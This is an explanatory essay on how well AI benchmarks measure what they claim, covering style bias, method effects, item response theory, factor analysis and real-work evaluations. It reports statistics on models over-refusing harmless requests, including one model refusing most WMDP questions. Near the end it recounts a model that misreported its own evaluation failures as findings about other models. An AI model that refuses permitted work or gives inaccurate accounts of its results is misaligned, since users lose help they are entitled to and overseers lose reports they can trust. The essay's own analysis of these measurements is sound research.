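Patwardhan and colleagues then prompted GPT-5 to convert its files to images and inspect them before submitting. The black squares disappeared, the share of PowerPoint files with serious errors fell to 64%, and the model's win rate rose by five percentage points. The prompt also told the model to check its work for correctness and avoid wordiness, so this experiment, unlike Soumik's, didn't keep the content fixed. Formatting may account for most of the five points, but the experiment can't show how much.

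Every lost comparison also counts the same, whether the fault was an ugly slide or a wrong diagnosis, so it is hard to tell from a loss how bad the work was. When other experts reviewed the tasks that GPT-5 had lost, they most often rated its work acceptable but weaker than the human's. About 29% of ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", including roughly 3% that were catastrophic, such as a wrong diagnosis.

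Graders also often disagreed about which work was better. Two experts agreed on 71% of comparisons, and OpenAI's automatic grader agreed with experts on 66%. The grading wasn't perfectly blind either, because Claude's work was often written in the first person and Grok's sometimes included the name "Grok".

Scores have risen a lot since then. In 2026, the *GDPval* conference poster put the best model at about 74% wins or ties, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* later reported 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These scores reflect both formatting and accuracy, so the increase could come from better-looking documents, more accurate ones or both.

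The most recent rankings use LLM judges instead of experts. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* gives Claude Opus 5.5 a rating of 1866, Muse Wonder Full 1857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro 1856, each with a margin of error of about 26 points, so the three are effectively tied. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* says that the judges receive each document both as text and as images of its pages. This lets them detect a chart that runs off the page, but an attractive layout may also affect their ratings. These judges are newer than the ones Soumik tested, and their biases may be larger or smaller.

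### Whether style should count

One objection to style control is that clear presentation is part of a good answer. Numbered steps make a recipe easier to follow, and a table makes five phones easier to compare. If a model uses them where they help, its users benefit, so an adjustment that removes the resulting votes also removes some real quality from the score. A single γ also gives lists the same average effect in a recipe as in a letter of condolence.

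Whether style should affect a score depends, as with format compliance, on what someone claims the score measures. One GDPval task is to produce an easy-to-follow, professionally branded PDF of instructions for booking rooms at a golf club. A grader who ignored the formatting would be grading a different task. Similarly, unadjusted votes are the right evidence for a claim that Arena's visitors prefer one model's answers to another's.

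When length and layout influence votes, those votes are weaker evidence that the preferred model reasons better or knows more. They could also mislead a company building a voice assistant, because its customers won't see bold type and may dislike listening to long answers. Style control gives this company a more useful ranking. But even the adjusted score doesn't measure accuracy, because voters can still prefer a confident mistake to a correct answer of the same length.

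When the claim is about content alone, randomized restyling is better evidence than statistical adjustment that style caused a difference, provided the rewriting hasn't changed the meaning. Restyling can also help show whether a low rating reflects worse writing or a grader's dislike of markup. For example, Lee and colleagues removed LaTeX commands from answers and found that most of the loss in quality remained.

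Length, the style feature that mattered most on Arena, is much harder than formatting to change without also changing the content. An evaluator can turn a list into prose and keep every fact, but shortening an answer usually means leaving something out, and padding an answer shows only how graders react to padding. Statistical adjustment can instead use the ordinary variation in length across all of Arena's votes, but evaluators then don't know why some answers were longer.

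Another option is to have graders judge content and presentation separately. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Briefcase v1.1*, a benchmark of business tasks, uses a checklist to judge whether the work meets the requirements and compares analytical quality and presentation separately. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in July that GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest presentation rating of any model but met only 42% of the checklist, compared with 56% for Claude Fable 5. Claude Fable 5 also led GPT-5.6 Sol in analytical quality, 1764 to 1592. If these ratings follow the usual Elo scale, on which a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1, Claude Fable 5 would win about 73% of their comparisons on analytical quality.

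The benchmark's headline score combines all three measures, so a buyer has to look at the separate results to see this difference. A consulting firm with its own designers would probably choose Claude Fable 5 and fix the slides itself.

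## Whether scores follow the construct or the test method

When graders score analysis and presentation separately, as in AA-Briefcase, readers can see which of the two a model is good at. Most benchmarks give only one score, so evaluators have to work out what it measures partly by comparing it with other scores. Tests of the same construct should rank models similarly, but two tests can also agree because they share a format or scoring method, which psychologists call a *method effect*.

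### Two constructs and two methods

*Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) proposed a way to tell these kinds of agreement apart. It treats every test as a combination of a trait (here, a construct) and a method. Researchers measure at least two constructs by at least two methods each, then put all the correlations in one table, the *multitrait-multimethod matrix*.

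Testing each of two constructs with the same two methods produces four tests, and so six correlations between pairs of tests. The table below lists invented values for these correlations. The constructs are reasoning and knowledge, and the methods are multiple choice and free answers graded by an LLM judge.

| Tests compared | What they share | Supports validity | Undermines validity |
|---|---|---|---|
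| Reasoning (choice) and reasoning (judge) | Construct | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| Knowledge (choice) and knowledge (judge) | Construct | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| Reasoning (choice) and knowledge (choice) | Method | 0.40 | 0.75 |
| Reasoning (judge) and knowledge (judge) | Method | 0.45 | 0.70 |
| Reasoning (choice) and knowledge (judge) | Neither | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Reasoning (judge) and knowledge (choice) | Neither | 0.25 | 0.35 |

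Campbell and Fiske want tests of the same construct to correlate well above zero, and more strongly than tests that share neither construct nor method. Ideally, they also correlate more strongly than tests that share only a method. The "supports" column meets all three conditions. In the "undermines" column, two tests with the same format rank models more similarly than two tests of the same construct. Someone who ran only the multiple-choice tests might conclude from the 0.75 correlation that reasoning and knowledge are nearly the same ability.

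Real matrices often look more like the last column. In one that Campbell and Fiske reprint, people answered verbal and pictorial questions about mechanical and electrical facts. The two mechanical tests correlated 0.61 and the two electrical tests 0.51. But the two verbal tests correlated 0.63 and the two pictorial tests 0.64, so the form of the questions mattered slightly more than the subject. Tests that differed in both subject and form still correlated 0.49 and 0.45.

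The psychologist Vernon estimated that 61% of the systematic variance in these scores came from a general factor common to all four tests, 21.5% from the form of the questions and 11.5% from the subject. Simple averages give nearly the same result. Tests that share neither form nor subject correlate 0.47 on average. Sharing a form raises the correlation by 0.165, and sharing a subject raises it by 0.09. The tests' average reliability, which is how well a test agrees with a repeat of itself, is 0.77. Dividing the three numbers by 0.77 gives 61%, 21% and 12%.

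Campbell and Fiske call the general factor "uninterpretable". Scores on the tests may correlate because people with workshop experience know more about both machines and circuits. But they could also correlate because all the tests use multiple-choice questions and the same answer sheets, and some people are more careful or more practiced at taking tests. A matrix can show the effect of a method only if some of the tests don't use that method.

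Graders can produce a method effect too. When schoolchildren rated one another, their ratings for courtesy and honesty correlated 0.74, but the courtesy ratings correlated only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. The children may have been rating how much they liked each other. An LLM judge that gives higher scores to answers with headings could similarly make scores on unrelated benchmarks correlate.

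### Comparing 48 benchmarks

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) applies these ideas to language models. The researchers ran 53 models from 31 families on 56 benchmarks, 17 for capabilities and 39 for safety. Because the benchmarks weren't designed to fill a matrix, the researchers labeled each one with the construct its makers said it measured, then compared pairs of benchmarks that shared a label with pairs that didn't. The labels are broad; "reasoning", for example, covers GSM8K, puzzles from the US law school admission test (LSAT), and a test of matching records in databases.

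They dropped four benchmarks on which the best model barely beat the median one and four more because extraction failures had distorted the rankings, which left 48. They found those failures by comparing their rankings with published ones, but only three models appeared in both, so they may have missed some.

For each pair of benchmarks, Desai and colleagues computed a Spearman correlation, which measures how similarly the two rank the models. It is 1 if the orders are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Capability benchmarks with the same label agreed well. But apart from summarization, benchmarks with different capability labels agreed just as well, and the average difference in correlation was zero to two decimal places. A model's rank on a reasoning benchmark predicted its rank on a knowledge benchmark about as well as it predicted its rank on another reasoning benchmark.

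The average correlation between safety benchmarks with the same label was 0.29 lower than for capability benchmarks. Many correlations among bias benchmarks, and among refusal benchmarks, were near or below zero. A company choosing a model by its bias score might therefore have picked a very different one depending on which benchmark it used.

### One ability or two

Two benchmarks can rank models alike overall even if models succeed and fail on them in different ways. Desai and colleagues therefore also looked at individual answers, using the simplest form of item response theory, the one-parameter model:

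P(correct) = σ(θ − b)

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the item's difficulty, and σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x) turns any number into a probability. A model whose ability equals the item's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. The chance is 73% if its ability is one unit above the difficulty and 27% if it is one unit below.

The researchers used the 37 benchmarks whose items are marked right or wrong. For each pair of benchmarks, they hid 20% of the answers and fitted the formula to the rest twice, once giving each model a single ability value, θ, for both benchmarks and once giving it a separate θ for each. If a model is good at MMLU and bad at the LSAT puzzles, a shared θ will be middling and predict its answers on both badly. If the two benchmarks draw on the same ability, using separate values barely improves the predictions.

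They then used AUC to measure how well each version predicted the hidden answers. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer had a higher predicted chance of being correct than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing would give 0.5. The table shows the average improvement in AUC from using separate abilities.

| Pair of benchmarks | Gain from separate abilities |
|---|---|
| Both knowledge | 0.002 |
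| Both reasoning | 0.016 |
| One reasoning, one knowledge | 0.011 |
| Both refusal | 0.021 |
| Both over-refusal | 0.010 |
| One refusal, one over-refusal | 0.062 |

Allowing separate abilities helps slightly less for pairs that mix a reasoning benchmark with a knowledge benchmark than for pairs of reasoning benchmarks. It would be expected to help more if reasoning and knowledge were distinct in these data, so the individual answers don't separate the two constructs any better than the rankings do.

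The test settings may partly explain this. The researchers allowed five tokens for a multiple-choice answer and ten for a short free answer, and told models to answer the LSAT puzzles with a single letter. A model without a hidden scratchpad can't work through a logic puzzle in five tokens. The researchers asked for brief working on GSM8K, but most of the other "reasoning" scores come from answers with no written reasoning. Tests that let models think at length might separate more clearly from knowledge tests.

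The one-parameter formula is also crude because it assumes that every item separates strong models from weak ones equally well. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption on eight safety benchmarks with up to 192 models, and the data contradicted it on all of them. Within each benchmark, some items separated models about ten times as sharply as others. Their two-parameter formula, σ(a(θ − b)), gives each item its own value of *a*, which measures how sharply it separates models.

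Estimating more parameters takes more data, though, and a benchmark study has only a hundred or so models, while a human exam may have thousands of test-takers. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues fitted the plain formula to half of their models, the 25 sharpest items in AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, kept only 28% of their apparent sharpness in the other half. Adding statistical assumptions that limit extreme values raised this to 68%. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, also warn that AI benchmark data often differ from the human test data that standard methods assume. A gap as small as 0.016 versus 0.011 is therefore no reason to think that reasoning benchmarks have less in common with each other than with knowledge benchmarks.

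### Whether format matters more than construct

Desai and colleagues next used a regression to predict the correlation between two benchmarks from whether they share a format and whether they share a construct. They sorted the reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks into three formats: multiple choice, free answers scored by exact match, and free answers scored by an LLM judge. The coefficient was 0.275 for sharing a format and 0.138 for sharing a construct. When the researchers distinguished only between benchmarks scored by an LLM judge and all others, the format coefficient rose to 0.526 and the construct coefficient fell to −0.058.

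The apparently strong method effect is hard to separate from an effect of construct, because LLM judges score all but one of the refusal benchmarks and none of the reasoning or comprehension ones. If reasoning and comprehension benchmarks agree because both depend on general ability, the regression still attributes their agreement to format, since neither uses a judge. This overlap probably also inflates the 0.275, though by less. Desai and colleagues got nearly the same result after switching to another judge model for some benchmarks, which rules out the peculiarities of one judge as the explanation but doesn't separate the effect of judging from that of refusal.

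The exception among the refusal benchmarks is a multiple-choice version of SG-Bench, which grouped with other multiple-choice tests rather than with the refusal tests that use a judge. We would expect this if scores followed the test method. However, this is only one benchmark, and choosing between two options may take a different skill from turning down a harmful request.

The bias benchmarks come closer to the comparison Campbell and Fiske proposed, because several of them score gender and race separately. If the scores followed the construct, gender scores from different benchmarks should correlate more strongly than gender and race scores from the same benchmark. Instead, the average correlation was 0.72 higher for pairs from the same benchmark than for pairs with the same target. Desai and colleagues note that "gender bias" may not be one coherent thing, which could explain why gender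 scores from different benchmarks don't match. It wouldn't explain why gender and race scores from the same benchmark correlate so closely, so these correlations are better evidence of a method effect than the regression is.

### What BBQ accuracy measures

BBQ is a set of questions that test whether models rely on social stereotypes. In one item, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model is asked who is strong. The correct answer is "not answerable", because the passage doesn't contain this information. A model might answer "John" because it is biased or because it reasons badly.

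Desai and colleagues used a *relabeling test* to find out whether BBQ accuracy belongs with the bias benchmarks or the reasoning benchmarks. They averaged its correlations with each group, ignoring sign. The average was 0.15 higher for the reasoning benchmarks, with a 95% interval from 0.07 to 0.23. They computed the interval by resampling whole families of models, since models in a family tend to behave alike.

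The scoring rule helps explain the result. Accuracy counts "John" and "Maria" as equally wrong, although only "John" fits the stereotype. BBQ also has a bias score, but developers report accuracy more often. BBQ accuracy was the only bias benchmark result that Desai and colleagues found in the releases of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. If a new model has higher accuracy than the last one, it may be less biased or just better at detecting that a passage doesn't answer the question.

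The relabeling test also moved DecodingTrust-Fair, another bias benchmark, toward knowledge by 0.14 (interval 0.05 to 0.24). In this benchmark, models predict whether a person earns over $50,000 from details such as age, education, race and gender, and they score lower if their predictions differ between groups. Scores correlate negatively with knowledge benchmarks, possibly because models with more knowledge of real inequality produce larger gaps. The relabeling test ignores signs, so its result doesn't show that the correlation is negative.

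BBQ accuracy probably tracks something broader than reasoning. Reasoning and knowledge benchmarks rank these models so similarly that BBQ may well track both. The bias benchmarks also agree poorly with one another, so BBQ could agree more with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks even if its agreement with reasoning benchmarks were not very close. The result is good evidence that BBQ accuracy depends on capability, but it doesn't show that bias has no effect.

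### Refusal and over-refusal

Over-refusal means turning down harmless requests, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer process. Desai and colleagues checked the relabeling test with OR-Bench, an over-refusal benchmark. OR-Bench stayed grouped with the other over-refusal benchmarks, with results between −0.62 and −0.52 for reasoning, knowledge and comprehension, so the test doesn't move every safety benchmark toward capability.

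Over-refusal also seems to be separate from refusal, since pairs of one refusal and one over-refusal benchmark gained far more from being modeled with separate abilities than any other combination. But part of this gain may come from the formula, because models that do well on refusal tend to do badly on over-refusal (average correlation −0.42), and a single θ can't raise scores on one benchmark while lowering them on the other. Desai and colleagues reversed the scores of privacy and unsafe-behavior benchmarks to avoid this problem, but don't mention doing so for over-refusal.

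Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used a method that allows tests to point in opposite directions, and it placed refusal and over-refusal tests on one scale, which they call refusal strictness. Ability on OR-Bench's hard subset, which tests over-refusal, correlated between −0.67 and −0.77 with ability on two refusal benchmarks. A model that refuses everything passes every refusal test and fails every over-refusal test, and a model that answers everything does the reverse. Many models may fall between these extremes without differing much in how well they tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

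At a correlation of −0.42, the two scores share only about 18% of their variance, and at −0.77 about 59%, so some models do better on one than their score on the other would predict. Over-refusal is clearly distinct from capability in these studies, but it is still unclear whether it is a separate construct from refusal or mostly the same one in reverse.

### BenchMIRT's two dimensions

Desai and colleagues started with labels and checked whether the scores fitted them. *BenchMIRT* (2026), from the nonprofit AI institute Ai2, instead uses a statistical model to infer the underlying abilities without labels, from 100 models' answers to more than 34,000 questions. The questions come from 16 benchmarks, six for general reasoning and ten for safety.

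BenchMIRT uses multidimensional item response theory, in which a model has several abilities and each item can depend on them to different degrees. With two abilities, a common formula is:

P(correct) = σ(a₁(θ₁ − b₁) + a₂(θ₂ − b₂))

For example, an item might depend heavily on reasoning (a₁ = 1.5) and only slightly on safety (a₂ = 0.2), with both difficulties at zero. A model with a reasoning ability of 1 and a safety ability of −1 would have a 79% chance of passing, since 1.5 − 0.2 = 1.3 and σ(1.3) = 0.79. A model with a reasoning ability of −1 and a safety ability of 1 would have a 21% chance. If the item came from a safety benchmark, the less safe model would usually score higher on it.

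The analysis found two main dimensions, which Ai2 identified as general reasoning and safety. Both appeared again each time the team repeated the analysis from scratch. The table shows how four benchmarks usually counted as safety tests correlate with each dimension. The direction of the safety dimension is arbitrary in the original, so the signs here are set to make positive mean safer.

| Benchmark | General reasoning | Safety |
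|---|---|---|
| BBQ | 0.85 | 0.06 |
| WMDP | −0.89 | −0.21 |
| HarmBench | 0.32 | 0.90 |
| XSTest | 0.46 | 0.53 |

WMDP asks multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Ai2 counts failing to give the dangerous answer as the good result, so more capable models get lower scores. That is fine if the score stands for hazardous knowledge, which WMDP was built to estimate. It is misleading as a measure of good behavior, because a model can get a high score through ignorance. A capable model can also get one by refusing to answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 666 of 1,000 WMDP questions in the runs by Desai and colleagues.

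HarmBench follows the safety dimension closely overall. Direct requests for help with something harmful, such as writing a phishing email, fit the dimension, and so do harmful requests with a longer context. But requests for copyrighted text, such as the lyrics of "What a Wonderful World", fit it much less well.

Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, found the same split in HarmBench results from 81 models. A model's ability on direct requests correlated at 0.785 with its ability on requests with context, but only at 0.451 with its ability on copyright requests. They suggest that copyright items depend mostly on what a model has memorized. A model that hasn't memorized a song's lyrics can't reproduce them, so it passes even if it doesn't refuse.

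Mixing these items also affects comparisons between companies. When Stewart and colleagues matched OpenAI and Anthropic models on overall refusal ability, the two groups still performed differently on 13 of the 398 items. When they matched the models on each kind of request separately, the groups differed on only one item. Much of the apparent difference on particular items may therefore come from averaging unlike requests together, although matching on separate abilities could also have hidden real differences between the companies.

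HarmBench isn't uniform even without its copyright items. Stewart and colleagues predicted hidden answers to the remaining items slightly better when they modeled separate abilities for direct and contextual requests instead of a single ability. They don't take this as proof of two distinct constructs.

### Where the studies agree

Desai et al. and Ai2 agree most clearly on BBQ. An earlier factor analysis by Burnell et al., which gave Desai et al. the idea of testing BBQ, also grouped it with reasoning. The evidence that BBQ scores depend heavily on capability is therefore fairly strong. The two new studies also agree on WMDP. Desai et al. found that privacy and unsafe-behavior benchmarks, including WMDP, correlated strongly and negatively with capability.

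They also agree that capability benchmarks have a lot in common. BenchMIRT did not produce a separate dimension for knowledge, even though Ai2's six reasoning benchmarks include MMLU-Pro and GPQA, which require a lot of it. But one would expect roughly two dimensions from a set of six reasoning and ten safety benchmarks, and Ai2 acknowledges that a different mix could reveal different abilities. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found three factors in their own eight safety benchmarks: refusal strictness, truthfulness, and handling of harm that depends on context. A single factor explained 47% of the variation in abilities, compared with 77% for three.

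The studies are less consistent on over-refusal. In BenchMIRT, the harmless prompts in WildJailbreak, which test for over-refusal, are more closely related to reasoning than to safety, unlike in the OR-Bench result. WildJailbreak's prompts may take more reasoning to recognize as harmless, or the two sets of models may differ. BenchMIRT covers only models released by March 2025.

The two studies also use several of the same benchmarks, so their agreement is less independent than it seems. A flaw in BBQ's questions, for example, would affect both. Their agreement is stronger evidence that a finding holds across different models and statistical methods than that it would hold with a new test of bias.

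### Other explanations for the correlations

Low agreement between benchmarks can mean that the construct has several distinct parts. The Apgar score, which doctors use to assess newborns, adds up five signs that need not rise and fall together, and a weak correlation between two of them wouldn't make the total useless. Safety may be similar, since a model can protect private data and still produce stereotypes. But if that is why safety benchmarks disagree, researchers shouldn't use one of them as a substitute for the rest.

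A low correlation can also mean that the tests are noisy. Random error multiplies the true correlation by the square root of the product of the two tests' reliabilities. If two constructs truly correlate 0.9 and each test has a reliability of 0.6, the scores will correlate only 0.54. This is why Campbell and Fiske put reliabilities in their matrix and warn against interpreting its other numbers without them. Desai and colleagues used only 30 items from MATH, so the resulting ranking of 53 models can't be very precise.

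High agreement can also arise when a general factor affects both scores. Among children aged five to fifteen, for example, shoe size correlates with vocabulary because both increase with age. The 53 models range from half a billion to hundreds of billions of parameters, and large models tend to do better at everything. Tests of reasoning and knowledge could therefore measure quite separate abilities and still rank these models in nearly the same order. Desai and colleagues did not remove this general factor, so their results show that the benchmarks fail to separate the two abilities among these models, but they don't show that the abilities are the same.

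Psychologists often check a new test against an established one, but Desai and colleagues found few, if any, benchmarks validated well enough to serve this purpose. They instead compare each benchmark with a group of others, which avoids relying on a single bad test but doesn't help if most of the group is bad. If five bias benchmarks all measured reading comprehension and a sixth measured bias, the sixth would appear to be the invalid one.

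Evaluators could settle some of this by changing the items. In the BBQ example, they could replace Maria with a second man and ask again who is strong. A model that still picks one of the men has misjudged what the passage says, whereas a model that now answers "not answerable" was probably relying on the stereotype. Evaluators could repeat this across the benchmark to estimate how many errors come from bias, without comparing against another bias benchmark.

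## Whether benchmarks predict anything beyond general ability

Desai and colleagues found that reasoning and knowledge benchmarks rank models in nearly the same order. A company that ran only one of them would miss whatever the others measure beyond general ability. Researchers study how much that is with factor analysis, a method psychologists developed for human mental tests.

### Why nearly all scores rise together

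Factor analysis starts from the correlations between tests and looks for a small number of unobserved quantities, called factors, that could account for them. In the simplest version there is one factor, f, and a model's score on benchmark j is:

zⱼ = λⱼf + εⱼ

Here zⱼ is the score on benchmark j, rescaled to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The loading, λⱼ, measures how closely the benchmark follows the factor, and εⱼ is everything specific to that benchmark, including random error. If one factor accounts for all the agreement between benchmarks, the correlation between any two equals the product of their loadings.

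Suppose a mathematics benchmark has a loading of 0.9 on the general factor, a coding benchmark 0.8 and a law benchmark 0.7. Mathematics and coding should then correlate at 0.72, mathematics and law at 0.63, and coding and law at 0.56. If, in a larger set of benchmarks, mathematics and coding correlated at 0.85 instead of 0.72, they would share something that the others lack, and researchers could add a second factor to represent it.

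In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that scores on different mental tests all correlate positively, and he proposed a general factor to explain this. Language models show the same pattern. In *One Capability or Many*, Zhu (2026) cites a study by Ilić and Gignac of 591 models on twelve tests, in which the average correlation between two tests was 0.73. The study's general factor correlated at about 0.6 with the number of parameters.

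Size is an obvious possible cause of the general factor in benchmark scores. When developers increase a model's parameters, training text and computation together, it gets steadily better at predicting the next word. Text from the internet contains arguments, calculations and historical facts, so better prediction tends to improve performance on many kinds of task. The general factor could reflect size, better training data, a real general ability or some mixture of these. Factor analysis can't identify which, because it only describes the correlations between scores.

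The number of factors is unsettled. Zhu mentions one study that found three factors in 29 models' results on 27 tasks, and another that found eight in 60 models' results on 44 benchmarks. The studies used different data and different rules for deciding when a factor is worth keeping.

### Taking model size into account

Kearns studied results from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public table of scores for models that anyone can download. These models' sizes are known, so the general factor can be compared with size. An ordinary factor analysis produced a single factor that tracked parameter count. According to Zhu, this factor explained 72% of the tests' shared variance.

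For each test, Kearns then fitted a curve that predicts a model's score from its size, and measured how far each model's score was above or below it. For example, a model with 70 billion parameters that scores 75% where the curve predicts 80% gets −5. A model with 8 billion parameters that scores 60% where the curve predicts 45% gets +15. Replacing the scores with these differences lowered the average correlation between tests from 0.64 to 0.48.

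Two tests that correlate 0.64 share 41% of their variance, and two that correlate 0.48 share 23%. Model size therefore accounts for a good part of the agreement, but far from all. Models that do better than their size predicts on one test tend to do so on others too, perhaps because their developers had better data or training methods.

Subtracting the size trend has a drawback, though. If large models really do reason better, the subtraction removes some of the ability that evaluators want to measure. Kearns's *structured capabilities model* is an attempt to avoid this by combining two existing approaches:

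- *Latent factor models*, the psychologists' approach, treat each score as the result of a few hidden capabilities plus measurement error. They ignore size, so the largest "capability" they find tends to be size under another name.
- *Observational scaling laws*, a computer scientists' approach, compress many benchmark scores into a few numbers and use those to predict performance on other tasks. They make no allowance for measurement error, so the compressed numbers also reflect accidents of the particular benchmarks.

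In the structured model, an AI model's size influences its capabilities, which in turn influence its scores, with some error. Greater size can increase reasoning ability, but two AI models of the same size can still differ in it. Kearns found that the structured model fitted the leaderboard better than latent factor models did, on measures that penalize unnecessary complexity, and that the dominant factor that had stood in for size disappeared. The structured model also predicted scores on benchmarks left out of the fitting more accurately than observational scaling laws did.

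The second comparison is more convincing, because a flexible model can fit the scores it was built on without capturing anything real. But better predictions don't prove that a factor labeled "reasoning" measures reasoning. The method also needs parameter counts, which the developers of the strongest commercial models mostly don't publish.

### Whether economic benchmarks form their own factor

Zhu also studied commercial models, using release date in place of size. The data came from Artificial Analysis' leaderboard on July 6, 2026, and cover 12 benchmarks and 421 configurations, where a configuration is one model at one level of reasoning effort. Only 96 configurations had scores on all 12 benchmarks, and the main results depend on those.

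Four of the benchmarks are "economic", meaning they imitate paid work or multi-step tasks that use tools. They are GDPval, Terminal-Bench v2.1 (command-line work), τ³-Banking (banking procedures) and τ²-Bench (tasks that require software tools). The other eight test areas such as graduate science, physics, long documents and instruction following. Zhu tested whether the economic benchmarks measure a distinct capability, and fixed the hypotheses and thresholds before the analysis.

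Every pair of the 12 benchmarks correlates positively, at 0.79 on average. After rescaling, each benchmark has a variance of 1, for a total of 12. The strongest common pattern accounts for 9.53 of that total, and the second strongest accounts for 0.91. To check whether the second pattern exceeds chance, Zhu repeatedly generated random data for 96 configurations and 12 unrelated benchmarks. The second strongest pattern in the random data accounted for 1.57 or more in 5% of cases, so 0.91 is no evidence of a second factor.

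Newer models do better at nearly everything, and release date accounts for about half of the variation in the leading factor. Zhu therefore subtracted the date trend from each benchmark's scores, much as Kearns had done with model size, and repeated the test. The results still supported only one factor, so the economic benchmarks failed this structural test.

Zhu also forced the analysis to produce three factors, to see how the benchmarks would group. These are some of the loadings after the date adjustment.

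| Benchmark | Factor 1 | Factor 2 | Factor 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval (professional work) | 0.84 | 0.13 | −0.04 |
| τ²-Bench (tool use) | 0.50 | 0.31 | −0.13 |
| AA-Omniscience (knowledge) | 0.69 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.04 |
| IFBench (instruction following) | −0.13 | 0.86 | 0.02 |
| CritPt (physics research) | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.99 |

"Economic" is a doubtful name for factor 1. All four economic benchmarks load mainly on this factor, which would fit a separate economic capability, but AA-Omniscience, a knowledge test that penalizes wrong guesses, loads on it more strongly than τ²-Bench does. The loadings are also imprecise, with a 95% interval from 0.10 to 0.78 for τ²-Bench.

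### Predicting a score left out of the analysis

Zhu's second test removes one economic benchmark and predicts its scores from the other eleven. The simplest useful predictor is a general index, each configuration's average score on those eleven. The alternative uses three factors, so that some benchmarks can count for more than others. Zhu estimated the factors and the prediction formula on four fifths of the configurations and tested them on the rest, then rotated the groups until every configuration had been in the test group.

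| | Average of the other scores | Three factors |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error, in standard deviations | 0.474 | 0.433 |
| Variance explained | 77.1% | 80.8% |

The general index predicts benchmark scores very well, but three factors predict them slightly better. They reduce the squared error by 0.037 (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055), or about a sixth. The improvement is clear for three of the four benchmarks, but the interval for τ²-Bench includes zero.

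These results come from ridge regression, which predicts from a weighted sum of the predictors and penalizes large weights. When Zhu used decision-tree learners, which predict through a series of yes-or-no splits, the general index did better than the three factors. The tree learners made larger errors than ridge regression with either set of predictors, probably because 96 configurations are too few for them to learn much from, so the ridge result deserves more trust. But the plan hadn't specified which learner would decide the matter, and an analyst who had committed to trees in advance would have reported the opposite conclusion.

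The ridge result, if it is right, is compatible with there being no separate economic factor. With 96 configurations, a new factor has to account for a lot of shared variance before anyone can tell it from chance, but much smaller patterns can improve a prediction. For example, scores on Terminal-Bench v2.1 might follow those on another command-line benchmark a little more closely than those on GPQA. A formula that gives the command-line benchmark more weight would then predict Terminal-Bench scores better than a plain average does, even if no economic factor exists.

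The patterns also aren't specific to economic benchmarks. Using three factors helped about as much in predicting the other eight benchmarks (0.048 on average, compared with 0.037 for the economic ones). A general index therefore discards some information about every kind of benchmark, which is a good reason for a leaderboard to publish the separate scores, but not evidence that GDPval measures something the academic tests miss. Testing that would have required withholding all four economic benchmarks at once, but Zhu used three of them to help predict the fourth.

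Zhu proposes that anyone introducing a new benchmark run both tests, and suggests that a benchmark that passes both "adds a construct". That seems too generous, because several benchmarks could pass both if they shared a judge that gives tidy layouts higher scores.

### Predicting real work

Both studies predict benchmark scores from other benchmark scores. A company buying a model wants to know how well it will do the company's work, and evidence of a benchmark's predictive validity has to come from outside the benchmarks.

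Epoch AI tried to get such evidence by giving six models 11 tasks drawn from its own work, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each task has a checklist of what Epoch would expect from an employee, and a score of 100% means that Epoch could hand the task over to the model (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

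Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest in October, with 65% each, but Epoch would have rejected or sent back all of their work. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their token limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about what those models could do. The same mistake produced the 0.08% score on GSM8K in Verma's runs with an eight-token cap, though here the model made it while acting as the evaluator.

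A month later, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six newer models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on Epoch's work. None met the employee standard, not even the two ranked highest on Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. A high rank on the index therefore doesn't show that a model can take over this kind of work.

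The index may not help much in choosing between the best models either, even if benchmarks share a general factor as strong as the one Zhu found. That factor is strong partly because leaderboards include old and weak models as well as the latest ones. A buyer usually compares a few of the best, whose general scores are close together, so most of the difference between them must come from something else. In Zhu's data, predictions from the general index were typically off by 0.474 standard deviations for a configuration's score on the left-out benchmark. If these errors are independent, two configurations with identical averages would typically differ on that benchmark by 0.474 × √2, or 0.67 standard deviations.

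Narrower benchmark scores capture some differences between models beyond general ability. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scores 166 on Epoch's overall index and Claude Fable 5.1 scores 164. On the software engineering benchmarks alone, Astra scores 164 and Fable 167. The software engineering scores would be more useful to a software company, though the two models did equally well on Epoch's tasks in October.

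Epoch's test has weaknesses of its own. It has about a dozen tasks, so a few bad results can move an average by many points. Epoch's researchers also wrote the checklists and work in an unusual field. The choice of tasks partly explains why no model met the standard. Hong and colleagues dropped a basic chart-making task because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step.

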